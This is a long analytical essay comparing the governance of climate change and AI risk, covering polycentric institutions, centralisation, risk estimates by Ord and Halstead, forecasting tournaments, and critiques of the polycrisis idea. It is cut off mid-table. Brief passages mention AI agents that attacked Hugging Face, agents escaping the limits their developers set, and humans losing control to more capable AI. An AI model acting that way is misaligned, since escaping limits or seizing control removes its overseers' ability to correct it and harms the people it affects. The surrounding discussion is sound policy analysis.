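Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, made a related case for polycentric systems, in which many centres of authority act independently under some general rules and adjust to one another. Her colleagues developed the idea in 1961 to describe American cities, where critics thought the mix of small and large public agencies was chaotic. Years of research on policing and other services found that the small agencies were often useful.

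Ostrom (2009), in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, argues against waiting for a global solution. A family that insulates its house saves money whatever other families do, and families that also bought efficient cars could reduce their emissions by around 30%. People are also more willing to make sacrifices when they can see others doing so, which is easier in a town than across the world. In a study of 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries, regular monitoring by the group itself was associated with better forest conditions, whether or not the group was formally organised.

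Ostrom also lists the weaknesses. A factory can move to a place with laxer rules, businesses struggle with policies that vary by region, some people contribute nothing, and the consultants who certify emission cuts are sometimes incompetent. She accepted global policies but opposed relying on them alone.

Several recent papers apply Ostrom's idea of many centres of authority to AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) predicts that networks of governments, companies and civil society will remain the main way of coordinating AI rules. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) supports a common approach to existential risks and basic rights, and experiments elsewhere. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) calls for coordinated action across social, planetary and safety problems. People who accept Ostrom's idea can therefore still disagree about how closely to link climate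 and AI policy.

### How the two problems differ

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that climate change and AI both involve long-term risks and a conflict between immediate profit and collective safety. But they differ in most of the ways that affect the design of an institution.

One difference between climate change and AI risk is how many actors have to agree. Billions of people burn fuel, and a climate deal between the United States and China alone would leave out more than half of the world's emissions. A climate treaty therefore needs almost every country to join, and negotiators accept slow talks to achieve that. Only a few countries produce the most advanced AI systems and chips. Members of a small group can watch one another and punish cheats, as the countries that hunted fur seals in the North Pacific did under a treaty Keohane and Victor describe. A few governments could probably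 do much of the work of governing frontier AI, at least until other countries catch up.

The things to be regulated have little in common either. Climate officials deal with fuels, farms and forests, while AI officials would deal with chips, training runs and finished models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, proposes a global registry of advanced chips. Few people can both audit a training run and measure the carbon in a forest, so a joint inspectorate might still work as two separate departments.

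Speed matters even more. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If governments had begun an AI treaty on that timetable when GPT-4 came out in 2023, it would take effect in 2034. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that regulators should be able to act early, on limited information, and revise their rules as they learn. Climate policy also has to adapt, but a company deciding whether to build a power station needs to know what the rules will be in twenty years. An institution that can give that assurance would probably struggle to rewrite its AI rules every six months.

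Climate and AI institutions would also need different rules on secrecy when checking compliance. Under the Paris Agreement, countries report on their own climate measures, and the system depends on those reports being public so that anyone can compare them with what is known about the countries' fuel use. An AI inspector might have to examine unreleased models and security systems, and publishing the details could help thieves or attackers.

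Climate policy and AI also differ in who gains from delay. In climate policy it is mainly fossil fuel producers, and oil exporters held up the UN convention's formal voting rules for years. In AI, delay helps whichever company is ahead, while its rivals may welcome rules that slow the leader. A climate institution therefore needs ways to compensate those who lose from its policies or exclude those who won't contribute, while an AI institution needs above all to convince each competitor that the others have stopped too.

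These differences stem from one that Keohane and Victor noticed within climate policy. Cutting emissions is hard because nearly everyone has to act, but one country could cool the planet alone by reflecting sunlight, and the others might need to stop it. Some AI dangers are of this second kind. If one AI laboratory in a hundred loses control of a dangerous system, the care taken by the other ninety-nine may not help much, whereas everyone else's emissions cuts still count when a country with 1% of the world's emissions ignores the Paris Agreement. Ostrom's case for local experiments therefore applies well to AI in hiring or schools, but poorly to the most dangerous systems.

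These differences show that a single set of members, rules and procedures would suit either climate change or AI badly, and perhaps both. They don't prove that the two need separate organisations, since one international body could have two departments, just as national governments handle both problems through different ministries. But if the departments had different members and procedures, belonging to the same organisation would make little difference.

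### Whether to centralise AI governance at all

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked the narrower question of whether one global institution should govern AI. They drew six considerations from the history of trade, environmental and other institutions, some for centralisation and some against.

Two considerations favour a central body. The first is that it can have more political power. The WTO is so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. The second is that a central body takes less work to participate in. Poorer countries and campaign groups have struggled to keep up with hundreds of separate environmental agreements.

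Central bodies tend to be slow and brittle. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails, everything it handles suffers. But Cihon and colleagues point out that powerful actors can also capture a scattered system, since they have the resources to attend every meeting, and that expiry dates and regular renegotiation can make a central body less brittle.

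The other argument against centralisation is the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. Something similar could easily happen with AI, because the leading countries are among those most likely to resist strict rules.

The last two considerations could favor either a single institution or separate ones. When several forums exist, countries can choose the one that suits them. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one body to another until they got what they wanted at the WTO, but campaigners also left a stalled forum and won a treaty banning landmines. A single body can coordinate rules so that they don't contradict each other, though separate bodies sometimes manage this on their own. For example, many separate trade agreements came together in the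 WTO after decades.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a central body could be worthwhile if it were well designed and covered a coherent set of issues, but that a bad one that proved impossible to replace would be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being, so they recommended monitoring it. Researchers would check whether the bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies work together, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. The OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) or a UN coordinating board could then review the findings regularly.

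It is difficult to see climate change and AI as the coherent set of issues they had in mind. The evidence since 2020 does not favour separate institutions either. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a body that China proposed, cites a 2025 survey of more than a hundred institutions that deal with AI, which found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe, and only a weak division of labour. Klein and Patrick hoped that different institutions would do different jobs, but so far many seem to be doing the same ones.

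Maas has since written a book on the subject. LawAI's summary of the book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, says that many approaches to AI governance will be too static unless they adapt to changes in technology, law and politics. A review, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), points out that the book never mentions an architect in its 600 pages. This is a fair description of the main weakness of separate institutions, since it may be nobody's job to keep them in contact.

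### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a separate treaty that helped with a related problem. Governments wrote it to protect the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that are also powerful greenhouse gases. The UN-backed scientific assessment of ozone depletion estimated in 2010 that the treaty was preventing emissions equivalent to about 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That was roughly five times the annual reduction that the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, aimed for between 2008 and 2012.

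*The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes the ozone treaty's success to clear scientific agreement, available alternatives, and financial help for poorer countries. Keohane and Victor consider the alternatives most important, and these often turned out to be cheap. It probably also helped that negotiators were dealing with a short list of chemicals. If they had insisted on settling carbon dioxide at the same time, they might well have failed to reach agreement on either.

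But many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but trap a lot of heat. Cihon and colleagues treat this as a prime example of what happens without a central authority, because the ozone treaty encouraged gases that added to warming. Governments did not agree to phase down HFCs until the 2016 Kigali Amendment, 29 years after the original treaty. According to the 2018 ozone assessment, HFCs could have added 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100 without the amendment, and should add less than 0.1 °C with it.

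Separate institutions left that big mistake uncorrected for a long time, but governments did correct it inside the ozone treaty, without merging anything. A duty to consult climate scientists before promoting a substitute might have led them to correct it years earlier, at very little cost.

The example supports separate institutions with strong contact, but it applies only partly to AI. Some of the same chemicals contribute to both ozone loss and warming, so banning CFCs helped with both. Climate change and AI have no such substance in common, so an AI treaty would be unlikely to slow warming unless it were designed to.

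### The danger of concentrated power

Others oppose joint authority because they worry more about someone taking over a powerful body and using it than about the body failing.

The most worrying version of this argument is in the economist Bryan Caplan's *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He thinks totalitarian governments have often collapsed because a new leader lost faith in the system, partly after comparing it with richer and freer countries. A totalitarian world government would have no such countries to compare itself with. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that one would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. He admitted that these numbers were guesswork. He also warned that fear of other catastrophes, including environmental ones, could be used to justify such a government.

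A council for climate change and AI would have far less power than a world government, so Caplan's figures don't apply to it directly. The more immediate worry is emergency powers, which governments tend to keep. The United States declared a national emergency during the Iran hostage crisis in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than forty years after the hostages came home. Luke Kemp, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on centralising AI governance, has written about a "stomp reflex", leaders' habit of responding to disasters by grabbing power.

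Putting several risks under one body makes emergency powers more dangerous. Suppose a council could take emergency powers over any of five risks, and each had a one-in-ten chance of causing an emergency in a given year. If the risks were independent, the council would hold emergency powers in about 41% of years. Five separate bodies would face the same number of emergencies, but each would hold powers in only one year in ten, and only over its own field. A council that could both ration electricity during a heatwave and control the most capable AI systems would also be a tempting target for capture.

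Weak institutions also carry a risk of tyranny, because AI could help a company or a government seize power when nobody is able to stop it. *The Digital Gorilla* says countries must coordinate to prevent catastrophic concentrations of power.

Supporters of joint governance can reply that a panel which writes reports cannot cut off anyone's electricity, and that there is little to gain from controlling a coordinating office that governments are free to ignore. Nearly all of the danger comes from binding authority, which many supporters do not ask for. This is a good argument, but it gives up the only kind of joint body that could have forced countries to lift the export bans in the drought example. It also leaves the two sides disagreeing mainly about whether shared assessment needs a permanent office or only a joint working group.

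Even an office that only writes reports would have some power. If it announced that the world faced an emergency, a government looking for an excuse to suspend elections could quote it. The office could reduce that risk by publishing its evidence and letting others decide whether to call the situation an emergency, but then its warnings would be easier to ignore.

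## The case for ranking the risks instead of joining them

Supporters of joint governance and supporters of separate institutions both expect governments to work on climate change and AI at the same time. A third group thinks there is too little money, expertise and goodwill for that, and wants most new effort to go to whichever risk is larger or more urgent. They may accept that the two risks are linked. But if one is a hundred times larger than the other, a link that makes the larger one slightly worse hardly changes which should get the next dollar.

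People who assign explicit probabilities to the two risks mostly rank AI first. The case for ranking climate change first depends more on harm people can already measure and remedies they know work.

### Ord's estimates

The best-known ranking comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. He explained both figures that year in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview with the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours.

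The AI figure is the product of two guesses. Ord gave a 50% chance that someone would build a system more intelligent than humanity this century, roughly in line with surveys of AI experts and the public. If that happened, he thought there was a 20% chance that people would lose control of their future to it, mainly because researchers were finding it extremely hard to make AI share human values. He would call that loss of control an existential catastrophe even if the AI kept people alive for its own purposes.

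For climate change, Ord looked for a way that warming could end civilisation and found none that convinced him. The oceans probably cannot boil away as they may have on Venus, however much carbon dioxide people release. Some models show a milder version with about 40 °C of warming, which he could not quite rule out. Permafrost and frozen methane on the seabed each hold more carbon than people have emitted so far, but scientists expect any release to be slow. Even with 20 °C of warming, large areas would probably remain habitable. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 therefore mostly reflects mechanisms that nobody has thought of. He points out that scientists did not discover nuclear winter until the early 1980s, almost forty years after the first atomic bombs.

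So both estimates largely reflect ignorance, but Ord treats ignorance about AI as far more alarming. He reasons that humans control the future of orangutans because we are more intelligent, and that something more intelligent than us might control ours. Anyone who finds that analogy weak has much less reason to accept the hundredfold gap. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord telling readers not to treat the estimates as objective or precise. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude.

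In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord judged that the climate risk had fallen. Emissions were clearly below the worst of the standard scenarios, and the IPCC had narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. He thought the picture for AI was mixed. Governments had begun to pay attention, but the world's largest companies were now racing each other. He took some comfort in language models not being agents by nature. There is less reason for that comfort now, because companies have since turned language models into agents, including the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

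### Halstead on climate change

In *Climate Change & Longtermism*, John Halstead (2022) examined the climate risk in much more detail. He had helped set up a fund for climate charities, so he was not hostile to the cause. He put the most likely warming on current policy at around 2.7 °C, with about a 5% chance of 4 °C and well under a 1% chance of 6 °C. A runaway greenhouse effect would need at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and he thinks the world does not have enough recoverable fossil fuel to reach that level. He built several models of the direct risk of extinction and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 in any of them.

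His estimate of the indirect risk matters more here, because a polycrisis works through indirect effects. In the scenario that worried him most, failed harvests cause civil wars, which draw in other countries and eventually the great powers. He put the resulting risk of existential catastrophe at around 1 in 100,000, and struggled to reach an estimate above 1 in 1,000. He thinks that anyone who wants to prevent a war between the United States and China should work on relations between the two countries.

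Halstead admits that almost no research exists on many of the steps in that model, and that its numbers may look more precise than they are. His best guess for the indirect risk is a hundred times lower than Ord's figure for climate change as a whole. The two define the risk a little differently, but they broadly share a method and a moral outlook. Because they still differ by a factor of a hundred on climate change alone, Ord's estimate that AI is a hundred times riskier than climate change is not very reliable.

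### What forecasters made of the risks

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tried to do better than individual guesses. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They argued in teams from June to October and could win money both for good forecasts and for persuading others. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts for 2100:

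| Outcome by 2100 | AI: experts | AI: superforecasters | Nuclear weapons: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 12% | 2.13% | 4% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 3% | 0.38% | 0.074% |

The superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times more likely than nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. The ranking therefore depends on which of these outcomes people most want to avoid. Hadshar's table does not include climate change, so the tournament cannot show that AI outranks it.

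*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in months of argument. Both groups had their own biases. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The wording of the questions may also matter. A discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* highlights a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when respondents gave odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had tested them.

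Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the experts had expected 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000.

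The surprise about AI should have made the superforecasters more worried, by their own reasoning. In a survey after the tournament, those who took part raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1% if they assumed that AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. But across all 38 questions with known answers, participants' accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-term risk, so the results give no good reason to trust either group's figures for 2100.

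Later surveys have not settled the matter. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions reflected the point of view of people who already feared extinction.

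*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives more alarming figures. In late 2025, its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. Environmental harm was one of the risks they still put above 10% if practical safety measures were taken, so even a ranking of AI risks doesn't fully separate them from climate change.

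### The argument from speed

A smaller risk can still deserve attention first if there is less time to deal with it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for research that led to today's AI, made this argument shortly after he left Google in 2023. He said he did not want to devalue climate change, but that AI "might end up being more urgent" (Das, 2023, *AI is a more urgent risk than climate change*). He also thought the climate remedy was easy to name. People had to stop burning carbon, he said, and eventually things would be all right (RT, *AI 'more urgent' risk than climate change*), but he could not say what they should do about AI.

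Hinton's deadlines have become much shorter. In September 2026 he said that perhaps only a year remained to put safeguards in place before people lost control of AI, according to TRT Haber's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Hinton* (in Turkish). He put the risk of catastrophic harm at 10–20%, a figure he called a gut feeling, in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. In November he predicted a crisis on the scale of Chernobyl in 2026 or 2027, perhaps an AI-enabled attack on a power grid or a week-long failure of the financial system, but thought the world would recover (summarized in Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*).

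*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as giving a 10–25% chance that something would go "really quite catastrophically wrong" with AI. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI"* (in Romanian) reports that in September 2026 he urged the industry to slow down because AI could outgrow people's ability to understand and control it. His appeal was only about AI, and neither he nor Hinton argued that governments should do less about climate change.

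These are informed opinions about timing, and the events of 2026 make them easier to believe than they were in 2023. Those events show that AI is moving fast, but not that climate change can wait. Urgency depends on when action stops working, which may be long before the harm occurs. Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that, on current policy, Halstead expects the sea to rise by about 75 centimetres this century and by 10 metres over 10,000 years. Later emissions cuts cannot undo ten years of delay unless someone also removes the carbon, and the machines that do this are barely in use yet.

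The lack of a known remedy for AI risk does not clearly favour putting AI first. It justifies paying for research, but gives little reason to expect the next billion dollars to buy much safety. Ord conceded in 2020 that work on AI might achieve more once people knew what form the technology would take. People know far more about that now, so the case for putting AI first is probably stronger than when he first made it.

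### The case for putting climate change first

People usually make this case in pieces rather than as a numerical ranking. The first argument is that heatwaves, droughts and wildfires killed tens of thousands of people in Europe alone this year, while nobody has yet died in an AI takeover. A government that moves money from climate change to AI risk gives up lives it could be fairly sure of saving in exchange for a reduction in risk that nobody can measure.

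Climate policy also has a record of success. Halstead, whose work people often cite for the other side, credits clean technology and government policy with much of the fall in expected warming, from about 4 °C to 2.7 °C. He adds that air pollution from fossil fuels kills millions of people, so burning less of them would save many lives even if the climate turned out to be less sensitive than scientists think. He also expects warming to do the most harm in poor countries that did the least to cause it, an injustice that is left out when risks are ranked by the probability of extinction.

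A more political argument, made in a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, is that talk of extinction serves the agenda of the companies that build AI and hinders regulation of the harm AI already does. Stories about an all-powerful technology can attract investors, and a company that claims to be preventing a catastrophe may persuade governments to trust it to do so. Critics could point to a short statement that many AI researchers and executives had signed the previous month, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not mention climate change.

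Commercial interest is a fair reason to be suspicious of an executive's numbers, but it doesn't make them wrong. Executives can also profit from playing down the risk. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, puts the chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030 at zero. Hinton replied in NDTV Profit that people who see no danger have a large financial interest in selling more. Hinton had left his job at Google before he began to speak freely.

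The climate-first case is strong if the aim is to prevent suffering that is already happening or nearly certain. It is much less persuasive to someone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that AI will end human control of the future. Deaths from heat are not evidence that this estimate is too high.

### How bad could climate change get?

Scientists have not looked hard at the worst cases of climate change, according to Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) in *Climate Endgame*, although low estimates of the risk assume that they have. Studies of 3 °C of warming or more are scarce relative to how likely it is, and IPCC reports have come to concentrate on 2 °C and below. Kemp and colleagues attribute this partly to the Paris targets, which drew researchers' interest to 1.5 and 2 °C, and partly to a scientific culture in which researchers fear sounding alarmist. None of the 14 special reports the IPCC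 had published by then was on catastrophic climate change. Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022), in *The existential risk space of climate change*, also found that researchers had defined and analysed the extreme end poorly. Yet climate change is among the best-studied catastrophic risks, as Beard and Kemp (2024) note in *Existential Change*, so the gap is in research on the extremes.

Kemp and colleagues give four reasons for concern:

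- Changes in climate played a part in the fall of several past societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions.
- Warming could set off other disasters, such as wars or epidemics.
- It could weaken food, water and financial systems until they fail together.
- It could leave people less able to recover from something else, such as a nuclear war.

According to one projection that assumes fairly high emissions and population growth, about 2 billion people will live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by 2070, up from 30 million today.

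Halstead said in the same year that there was a large and rich literature on warming of up to 4.4 °C. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because people can be better fed on average and still face a disastrous year, especially if exporters stop selling. Halstead relies on studies that add up the damage to farming, health and other sectors, which suggest that food consumption per person will be higher than today even at 4 °C. Kemp and colleagues care more about bad years and their consequences. They cite a study of the world's top four maize-growing regions, in which the chance of losing more than a tenth of production in any one year rises from 7% at 2 °C to 86% at 4 °C.

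Ord disagrees more plainly with Kemp and colleagues about climate sensitivity. He takes from the latest IPCC assessment that it is 95% likely to be below 5 °C, while they cite the same assessment for an 18% chance that it is above 4.5 °C. If both are right, there is about a 13% chance that it is between 4.5 and 5 °C, which seems too high for such a narrow range.

*Climate Endgame* gives no probability of extinction and does not rank climate change above AI. It proposes "integrated catastrophe assessments", which would study climate change together with other global dangers, so it supports shared assessment better than it supports any ranking. It also shows that nobody should treat 1 in 100,000 as a measured quantity.

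### What a ranking leaves out

Comparing only the direct probabilities leaves out whatever each risk adds to the other. In *The Precipice*, Ord offers a way to count such contributions as risk factors. Halstead replies that other risks have indirect effects too, and that larger direct risks should usually have larger indirect effects. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but it could easily fail for a slow pressure like warming, which acts on nearly every country and system at once. His own estimate of the indirect risk mainly covers war, so it is little help in judging whether a hotter, hungrier world would be worse at governing AI.

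Ranking risks by total size also differs from ranking them by the value of extra effort. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an additional $10,000, and both groups gave AI the largest share. The organisers also asked how participants would divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing yet on catastrophic risks. By the end, the superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear weapons and the second largest to AI.

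Halstead ranked the risks by the value of extra effort. He compared roughly $1 trillion of spending on climate change with tiny sums for the other risks, and argued that an extra dollar would do more good if spent on the others. He also wanted governments to spend more on climate change, so anyone who quotes him to justify cutting climate budgets has misread him. His comparison is now dated, because far more people were working on AI safety in 2026 than in 2022, and each extra dollar spent on it probably achieves less than the first ones did.

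Supporters of ranking can still accept joint institutions. In his 2024 talk, Ord hoped for international norms, treaties and governance to deal with existential risk as a whole, and he welcomed the UN's interest in the subject. Somebody also has to do the ranking, and a joint office could compare the two risks on one scale. It would provide the kind of shared assessment that supporters of joint governance want, even if it then advised governments to put nearly all new money into reducing AI risk. Supporters of ranking should oppose a joint body that splits its effort evenly to keep its members happy.

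### Evidence that would change the order

Ord said in 2020 that he would be much less worried about AI if advanced systems only answered questions and nobody could or would turn them into agents. Developers have since turned such systems into agents. People who rank AI as the top risk could still change their minds if researchers found a reliable way to check what a system is trying to do, or if very capable agents worked for years without serious loss of control. Hinton's forecast is easier to test. If 2027 ends without an AI crisis on the scale he describes, his timing would deserve less trust, though the longer-term danger might be just as great.

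Climate change could move ahead of AI in the ranking if warming ran well ahead of projections, or if stress tests of food and financial systems showed that plausible harvest failures could make several of them fail at once. Someone who ranks climate change first should reconsider if an AI accident or attack killed thousands of people, and perhaps sooner if AI agents kept escaping the limits their developers set.

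Any of these findings could shift effort from one risk to the other, but none would by itself persuade supporters of ranking to favour joint governance. They would need evidence that a large part of the AI danger depends on climate-driven crises, or the reverse, and that a dollar spent on the connection between the two risks prevents more harm than a dollar spent on the larger risk alone.

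## Objections to the polycrisis frame, and the evidence that crises are entangled

People can reject the polycrisis frame and still worry a great deal about climate change, AI or both. Some think the word "polycrisis" is empty or politically harmful. Others doubt the factual claim behind it, that crises in different systems increasingly set one another off. Doubts about the facts matter more for joint governance, because any links between the two risks would remain even if governments stopped using the word.

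### A new name for an old condition

At Davos in January 2023, the historian Niall Ferguson called the polycrisis a "mirage" and the world's troubles "just history happening". The same month, the political scientist Daniel Drezner and the columnist Andreas Kluth published articles sceptical of the word. In *Polycrisis in the Anthropocene*, Lawrence (2024) collected and replied to these and other criticisms. He is not a neutral judge, since he co-wrote the Cascade Institute's guide, but he concedes a good deal to the critics.

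He agrees that people use the word loosely. A draft of *The Causal Mechanisms of Global Polycrisis* (2023), the main paper he wrote with his co-authors, called it "a buzzword with little substantive content". They responded with a precise definition and the model of stresses and triggers. This answers the charge when people stick to the definition, but not when speeches use "polycrisis" just to mean that a lot is going wrong. Researchers don't fully agree on the meaning either. A team of scholars who compared interpretations of the word found disagreement about what causes a polycrisis, according to an article from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. They did find agreement that it was more than a buzzword, but people who have built research on the word are probably inclined to defend it.

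Critics also point out that crises have always intersected, citing the oil shocks of the 1970s, the world wars, the Thirty Years War and the bubonic plague. Lawrence accepts that the present polycrisis is not the first, but thinks it is new in that the world's societies are much more densely connected and people have pushed several of the Earth's natural systems past safe limits. Both claims are plausible, and these conditions could let crises spread more easily, but neither claim shows that crises now spread more than they used to.

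Ferguson may not disagree with Lawrence as much as his remark at Davos suggests. His 2021 Bloomberg column was headlined "The world's cascade of disasters is not a coincidence". He seems to object to the claim that the polycrisis is new rather than to the idea that disasters are connected.

Kluth goes further and wants governments to go back to handling crises one at a time. That doesn't follow from the problem being old. If crises have always made one another worse, officials have always had a reason to watch the links between them. Past cases may even help them do it. Daniel Hoyer and his colleagues have built a database of about 150 cases in which a society faced several crises at once. The outcomes ranged from collapse to reform, and the causes that stood out were falling living standards, too many people competing for elite positions, and governments running out of money. The philosopher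 Ville Lähde, by contrast, thinks the present is so unusual that we can learn almost nothing from history. That seems too strong, since past cases are the only evidence of how such episodes end.

The economist Noah Smith makes a better objection, which is that people who talk about a polycrisis overestimate how connected the world's problems are and overlook the buffers that absorb shocks. In 2022, for example, Europe lost most of its Russian gas. Prices soared, but this also led households and factories to use less gas and brought in shiploads from elsewhere.

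Lawrence doesn't really rebut Smith's objection. He asks what concept would describe the present better, and he admits that his team's diagrams of the polycrisis contain only self-reinforcing feedbacks, with the dampening ones left for later. This is a serious gap, because a diagram with only self-reinforcing feedbacks will always show things getting worse. He also admits that some of the arrows are speculative, including those from extreme weather through mass migration to violent conflict. The objection stands until somebody measures the buffers as well as the self-reinforcing feedbacks.

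### Capitalism as the common cause

A different group of critics thinks the word "polycrisis" makes the world's problems look less connected than they are. The development economist Güney Işikara argues that talk of complexity serves to "conceal the culprit", which he takes to be capitalism. Farwa Sial made a related criticism in a 2023 essay, "Whose polycrisis?".

The most recent version comes from the economist Thomas Palley, who accepts the term "polycrisis". *Capitalism and the polycrisis* (Palley, 2026) lists six crises: economic instability, inequality, AI and robotics, a political drift towards "proto-fascism", American militarism with its risk of nuclear war, and ecological catastrophe. On what he calls the liberal view, these are "bad apples", separate crises that may happen to worsen one another. He attributes this view to Adam Tooze, who popularised the term. Palley himself thinks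 capitalism produces all six.

This amounts to a claim about a common stress. If Palley is right, climate change and AI risk could worsen together for decades without either affecting the other. The remedy would be to change how economies work. A joint council for climate and AI would treat only the symptoms, as would two separate bodies in close contact.

Profit explains part of both risks, but the Soviet Union emitted enormous amounts of carbon dioxide without capitalism, and governments would want AI for their armies under almost any economic system. Palley could reply that today's state oil companies sell into a capitalist world market and that military rivalry is partly about protecting wealth, but then it is hard to see what evidence would count against his argument. He says that his choice of six crises is a matter of judgement and that others could add or remove some without affecting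 the argument, but a cause that explains any list of crises is difficult to test.

Lawrence similarly complains that such critics treat capitalism as one all-encompassing thing and oversimplify the causes of the crises. But he accepts their underlying worry that abstract language about systems can hide the people who made the decisions. An arrow from "energy" to "climate" on a diagram, for example, leaves out any company that lobbied against a carbon tax. He thinks good systems analysis can show how powerful actors shape the rules in their own favour, but admits that his team's main article only hints at politics. The objection that capitalism is the single cause is therefore weak, but critics can still fairly object that the frame lets particular actors avoid blame.

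### Countries that have been here before

The word "polycrisis" can also sound like rich countries presenting an old experience as a new discovery. People who lived through drought, a debt crisis and a civil war in the 1980s already knew that crises come together, long before the idea was discussed at Davos.

Yuen Yuen Ang, a political economist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks "polycrisis" expresses the fears of Western elites who are watching an order that suited them fall apart. She also thinks the term paralyses people because it names a problem without offering a way out. She proposes "polytunity" instead, meaning the chance to rethink how countries develop while old arrangements are breaking down.

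The strict definition of a crisis strengthens part of this objection, because it excludes hunger that persists at the same level for thirty years but could include a sharp rise in European food prices. Lawrence acknowledges that any definition of crisis affects whose problems get attention and which harms people accept, but he does not say how to correct for this.

He answers the objection about paralysis more fully. He agrees that talk of vast systems can make people fatalistic, but thinks the same analysis can reveal places where a small action has a large effect, though there are few worked examples so far. It would be fairly easy to test whether the word "polycrisis" discourages people by giving officials the same facts with and without it. "Polytunity" could fail a similar test. A family whose harvest has just failed may not see the opportunity, and the people best placed to take advantage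 of a breakdown often already have money and power.

### A crisis with no end date

Another worry is that calling everything a crisis encourages governments to claim exceptional powers. Security scholars use the term "securitisation" for when a leader presents an issue as a threat to survival to justify measures that normal politics would not allow. Leaders often say they need such powers to prevent panic and disorder, but research on past disasters suggests that people mostly behave better than leaders fear.

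The word "polycrisis" is itself a problem, apart from the danger of giving one body emergency authority over several risks. Emergency powers are tolerable mainly because they are supposed to end, as a flood emergency does when the water goes down. A polycrisis spans food, energy, health, security and more, and something is nearly always wrong in at least one of these areas, so emergency powers justified by a polycrisis might never end.

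The strict definition offers some protection, but Lawrence's examples show that even a careful author can stretch it far. He argues that the whole geopolitical system is in crisis because the major powers no longer agree on basic rules, and he treats Russia's invasion of Ukraine as one manifestation of that crisis, which could easily last for decades. The objection is a good reason to keep the word out of emergency laws, but it has no bearing on whether climate change and AI affect each other.

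### Do shocks increasingly happen together?

The best attempt to check the factual claim is *Dynamics of the polycrisis* (2025), a study led by Louis Delannoy of the Stockholm Resilience Centre. He and his colleagues counted shocks, meaning sudden events with noticeable effects, in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. They chose shocks rather than crises because it is hard to say how large a crisis is or when it starts and stops.

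They sorted the shocks into six categories and took the data from existing sources:

| Category | Examples of what it includes |
|---|---|
| Climatic | Droughts, floods, storms, extreme temperatures, wildfires |
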